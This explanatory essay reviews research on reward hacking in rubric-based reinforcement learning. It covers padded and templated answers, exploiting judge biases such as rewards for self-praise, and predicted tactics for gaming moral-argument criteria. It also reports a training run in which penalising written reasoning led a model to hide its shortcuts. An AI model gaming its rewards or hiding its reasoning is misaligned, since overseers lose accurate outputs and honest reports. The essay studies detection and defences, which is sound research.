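In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer medical questions, with the cheap model GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored Qwen3-8B's answers to a separate set of test questions. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%.

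On science questions, the score given by the stronger judge fell about 22 points from its peak. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

A model can exploit a judge that misapplies the rubric, or a rubric that leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied these problems separately, again with medical and science questions. To measure the judge's errors, it calculated how much of the credit the model had newly gained on individual criteria was unanimously rejected by three stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge, it did not rise and stayed between 15% and 28%.

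Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of these errors into three groups. In 36%, the judge gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer had only implied or had left out. In the rest, it accepted something on roughly the right topic. For example, it might credit an essay with describing the objection about pressure because the essay mentions vulnerable patients. The better judge made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions.

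The problem persisted even with a good judge because the rubric itself was incomplete. Three leading models compared medical answers from before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. With the rubric, they chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

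A likely explanation is that these rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to including something and only 8.6% to being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this explanation is correlational.

### Length, format and tone

Judges may also reward features that the rubric does not mention. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier findings that model judges favour long answers, flattery and certain surface forms. To study how a model learns to exploit such preferences, they deliberately built some into the scoring. An ordinary judge marked each answer, and a second judge added a bonus if the answer contained a chosen feature (particular words, a particular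 format, a blessing, or praise for the answer itself).

Wang and colleagues tried each bonus on two sets of tasks, and the model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases. Ordinary training raised the model's score on HealthBench, a medical test, from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1, below its score before training.

The model tended to discover a bonus sooner when the feature it rewarded was already more common in good answers. If the same is true of moral essays, a model might quickly learn to write phrases like "critics rightly worry", because good essays do discuss critics' worries.

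None of these bonuses was for a confident tone, though self-praise is similar. Henselmans and colleagues found that defences with low marks for sufficiency contained more words like "might" and "perhaps", which is some indirect evidence that judges reward confidence. A model trained on such marks could learn to sound more certain without having better reasons.

### Training on moral dilemmas

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, trained two models to do well on MoReBench, the collection of moral dilemmas with expert checklists. Using GPT-5 as the judge would have cost too much, so they trained a much smaller model to imitate its marks. The reward was

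(positive weight earned / total positive weight) − (negative weight incurred / total negative weight)

The earlier checklist about a patient who asks a doctor for help to die gave 3 points for covering pressure, 2 for palliative care and 1 for legal risk, and took off 3 for advising the doctor to falsify records. A response that covers pressure and legal risk now gets 4/6, or about 0.67. If it also advises falsifying records, it gets 0.67 − 1, or about −0.33. An empty response now gets 0.

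Zhang and colleagues compared five training methods. The best one raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.37 to 0.67 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.44 to 0.69. On a second set of dilemmas, which require reasoning within a particular moral theory, Qwen's score rose from 0.45 to 0.76 and Llama's from 0.49 to 0.74.

These are large gains, but it is unclear how much the models' moral reasoning improved. The small judge agreed with GPT-5 on 87% of the main set and only 69% of the theory set, yet the gains were about the same on both. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o-mini agreed with stronger judges on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the model being trained still learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini. The agreement figures are not strictly comparable, but they are reason enough to have a different judge, or people, mark the trained models' answers, which Zhang and colleagues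 do not report doing.

The researchers had expected moral questions to need a training method that preserves variety, because people with different values can defend different answers. The method designed to do this scored 0.60 with Qwen, below the best method's 0.67. For each of several questions, they also mapped 500 high-scoring answers by meaning. Answers to moral questions clustered more tightly than answers to mathematical ones.

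In one dilemma, a brand offers a fashion blogger career opportunities in return for a positive review of a poor dress. Zhang and colleagues print six answers, two from each of three training methods. All six list the considerations, give the pros and cons of two options, and recommend an honest but constructive review along with a private message to the brand.

This template may simply be good advice, but the rubric may also reward it whatever the question. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* suggests that good moral answers naturally cluster around a few appropriate frameworks. *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment*, a 2026 conference paper with the same design, limits the finding to "current rubric-grounded rewards". That caution seems right, because both explanations predict similar answers. If people with different values wrote strong answers that broke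 the template, and the judge marked them down, that would be evidence that the rubric was responsible.

### How a model could game each criterion

Researchers have seen models pad their answers during training on medicine and science. The other tactics below are predictions, though some depend on mistakes that judges already make.

An essay could meet the acceptability criterion with a premise that is too vague to reject, such as "dying people deserve dignity", which supporters and opponents of assisted dying both say. A judge who applies Govier's conditions strictly would ask what the premise means, but a judge who only asks whether a reasonable person would accept it would let it pass. A judge might also read a more precise claim into the premise, as the judges in medicine and science did when they gave credit for content that an answer never stated.

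Relevance is easy to fake if a rubric gives marks for mentioning considerations. An essay could mention palliative care, religious belief, the cost of treatment and the feelings of relatives, then reach a conclusion that would be the same without them. This failure most closely resembles the padding researchers have observed. A judge could test for it by deleting each consideration in turn and checking whether the argument becomes weaker.

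If a rubric gives marks for answering objections but doesn't name them, a model could learn to choose easy ones. For example, an essay defending assisted dying could carefully refute the idea that suffering improves people's character and never mention pressure from relatives. Naming that objection in the rubric would help, but the essay might then answer the weaker objection that someone could force patients to die, and a judge who matches topics loosely would still give it the marks.

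A model can also affect which critical questions it has to answer by choosing how to present its argument. The scheme for analogy has only three questions, none of them about bad consequences, so a model rewarded for the share of questions it answers well could learn to present every argument as an analogy.

An essay is easier to keep consistent if it discusses only one kind of patient. An essay that never mentions people with chronic illnesses cannot be inconsistent about them, but it also leaves out the hard question of where the law should stop.

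A model that loses marks whenever it weakens a claim could learn never to concede anything, even when the evidence warrants it. Rewarding concessions could lead the model to make trivial ones, such as that the subject is difficult.

### Why gaming is harder to detect in moral arguments

If a model learns to write convincing proofs that contain gaps, a computer can check each line and reject the faulty proofs. In medicine, Mahmoud and colleagues could count false claims, which became more common as training went on. People can also check the factual claims in an essay on assisted dying. But if a trained model starts using a different moral premise, these checks can't show whether the new premise is better or the judge just prefers it.

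Yang and colleagues treat a rise in the training judge's score alongside a fall in a stronger judge's score as the main sign of reward hacking. They point out that a judge that is always too harsh by the same amount cannot produce this pattern. On a moral question, however, a judge's harshness may depend on the conclusion. Suppose the training judge favours legalising assisted dying and the stronger judge opposes it. As the model learns to argue for legalisation, the training judge's score will rise and the stronger judge's will fall, even if the arguments are as good as before. If both judges favour legalisation, both scores may rise while the arguments get worse.

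The designer can reduce this problem by asking the model for essays on both sides throughout training and by testing each judge for bias with matched pairs of essays.

Reading answers one at a time is also a poor way to detect gaming. Wang and colleagues tested two automated monitors that judged each training step separately, and both missed the exploitation in three of the six cases. AI agents that could search the whole training log and compare early answers with late ones found it in all six. A single essay with a vague premise may not look suspicious, but comparing several hundred essays could show that the model has stopped using precise premises. This would still be harder than Wang and colleagues' task, because software can identify a blessing more easily than a vague premise.

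Mahmoud and colleagues devised a test that needs no judge. It measures how closely the model's ordinary answers resemble those it would write if it could see the rubric. Its results correlated with the stronger judges' rubric scores at between 0.91 and 0.97. The test can show when training has stopped helping a model meet the rubric, but not whether the rubric is good.

### Hiding or changing the criteria

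Hiding the rubric from a model is not enough to stop it from learning what the judge will accept. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the model saw only the question during training, but it learned this from the rewards.

Yang and colleagues removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step, so that no single trick would work every time. With half removed, the average score the stronger judge gave late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

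These gains are useful, but they did not stop the decline. The science score still fell about 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 under the full rubric. The best score during training hardly changed in medicine and rose by about two points in science, so a developer with a trustworthy second judge could get much of the benefit by stopping training early. Removing 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than removing none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the model's answers also gave slightly worse results, perhaps because it increased the reward for criteria the model was already learning to exploit. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

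Removing similar criteria together helped further. The rubric for the essay on assisted dying, for example, has one line for describing the objection about pressure and another for answering it. If only one is removed, a model can still earn marks by mentioning pressure.

*RubricArmor* also proposes repairing a rubric before training begins. MoReBench's criteria may need this, since Zhu and Lazar traced part of the models' low scores to them. A model trained on the original criteria would learn the checklist writers' habits along with their moral insights.

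### Penalties

Most of the weight in the medical and science rubrics was for including things, so an obvious remedy is to deduct marks for errors and irrelevant material. Cooper and colleagues' rubric for critiques already does this. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest it as a next step for training but have not tested it.

A penalty can also teach a model to hide what it is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

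Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, so it seems to have been taking more shortcuts while writing about them less. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

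The same could happen with arguments. If a rubric deducts marks for admitting that safeguards miss some patients, a model may learn to leave this out, because that is easier than finding better safeguards. Penalising a false claim or a misstated objection is safer than penalising an honest statement of a weakness.

### Requiring quotations

Another remedy is to make the judge point to the passage that earned each mark. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called RULERS, which turns a rubric into a fixed checklist. A judge marks each item 0, 1 or 2 and cites evidence from the text. Where possible, a program checks that the text contains this evidence. The system then adjusts the scores to match human markers' scale, using 200 texts they have already marked.

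On argumentative essays, RULERS with GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini scored about 0.71 for agreement with human markers, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Four other methods using the same models scored between 0.39 and 0.56. Their lack of the final adjustment probably explains part of the gap, but Hong and colleagues report that it does not explain all of it.

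Quotations should make it harder for a judge to credit something the essay never mentions, but they do less to prevent loose matching. The essay may contain the sentence "we must protect vulnerable people", and the judge may still wrongly accept it as a description of the objection about pressure. Human markers' scores for finished essays also cannot show how well the system would work as a reward, because the writers did not have thousands of attempts to learn what its judge would accept.

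### Live questions and expert checks

A judge could also question the model after reading its essay. If the essay says that dying people deserve dignity, the judge could ask whether someone dying slowly of a chronic illness deserves the same help. A memorised template would be less useful because the question depends on what the model has written.

None of these training experiments included such questions, so we don't yet know whether they would help. Models can write useful critical questions but have been poor at recognising which ones are useful, so automatically generated questions might be too easy. The model being trained could also learn to give smooth answers that concede nothing.

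The experiments also did not test spot checks by experts, but there is a good case for them. Yang and colleagues used their stronger judge only occasionally because it cost twenty times as much as the training judge, and that was enough to reveal the decline. Experts cost even more, but they could read only a sample. If a model games the rubric in 5% of its essays, a random sample of 50 has about a 92% chance of including at least one such essay (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92), though the experts would still have to recognise it.

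They would have a better chance if they compared essays from before and after training, without knowing which was which and without using the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges noticed the decline in quality only when they judged without the rubric. The experts should include both supporters and opponents of assisted dying. If both groups say that the later essays are vaguer or avoid the hardest objection, their views about the law are unlikely to be the reason. If only the opponents prefer the earlier essays, the model's conclusions may have changed more than the quality of its arguments.

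Developers should keep the experts' marks out of the reward. Otherwise the model will learn to please the experts too, and their marks will no longer be an independent check.
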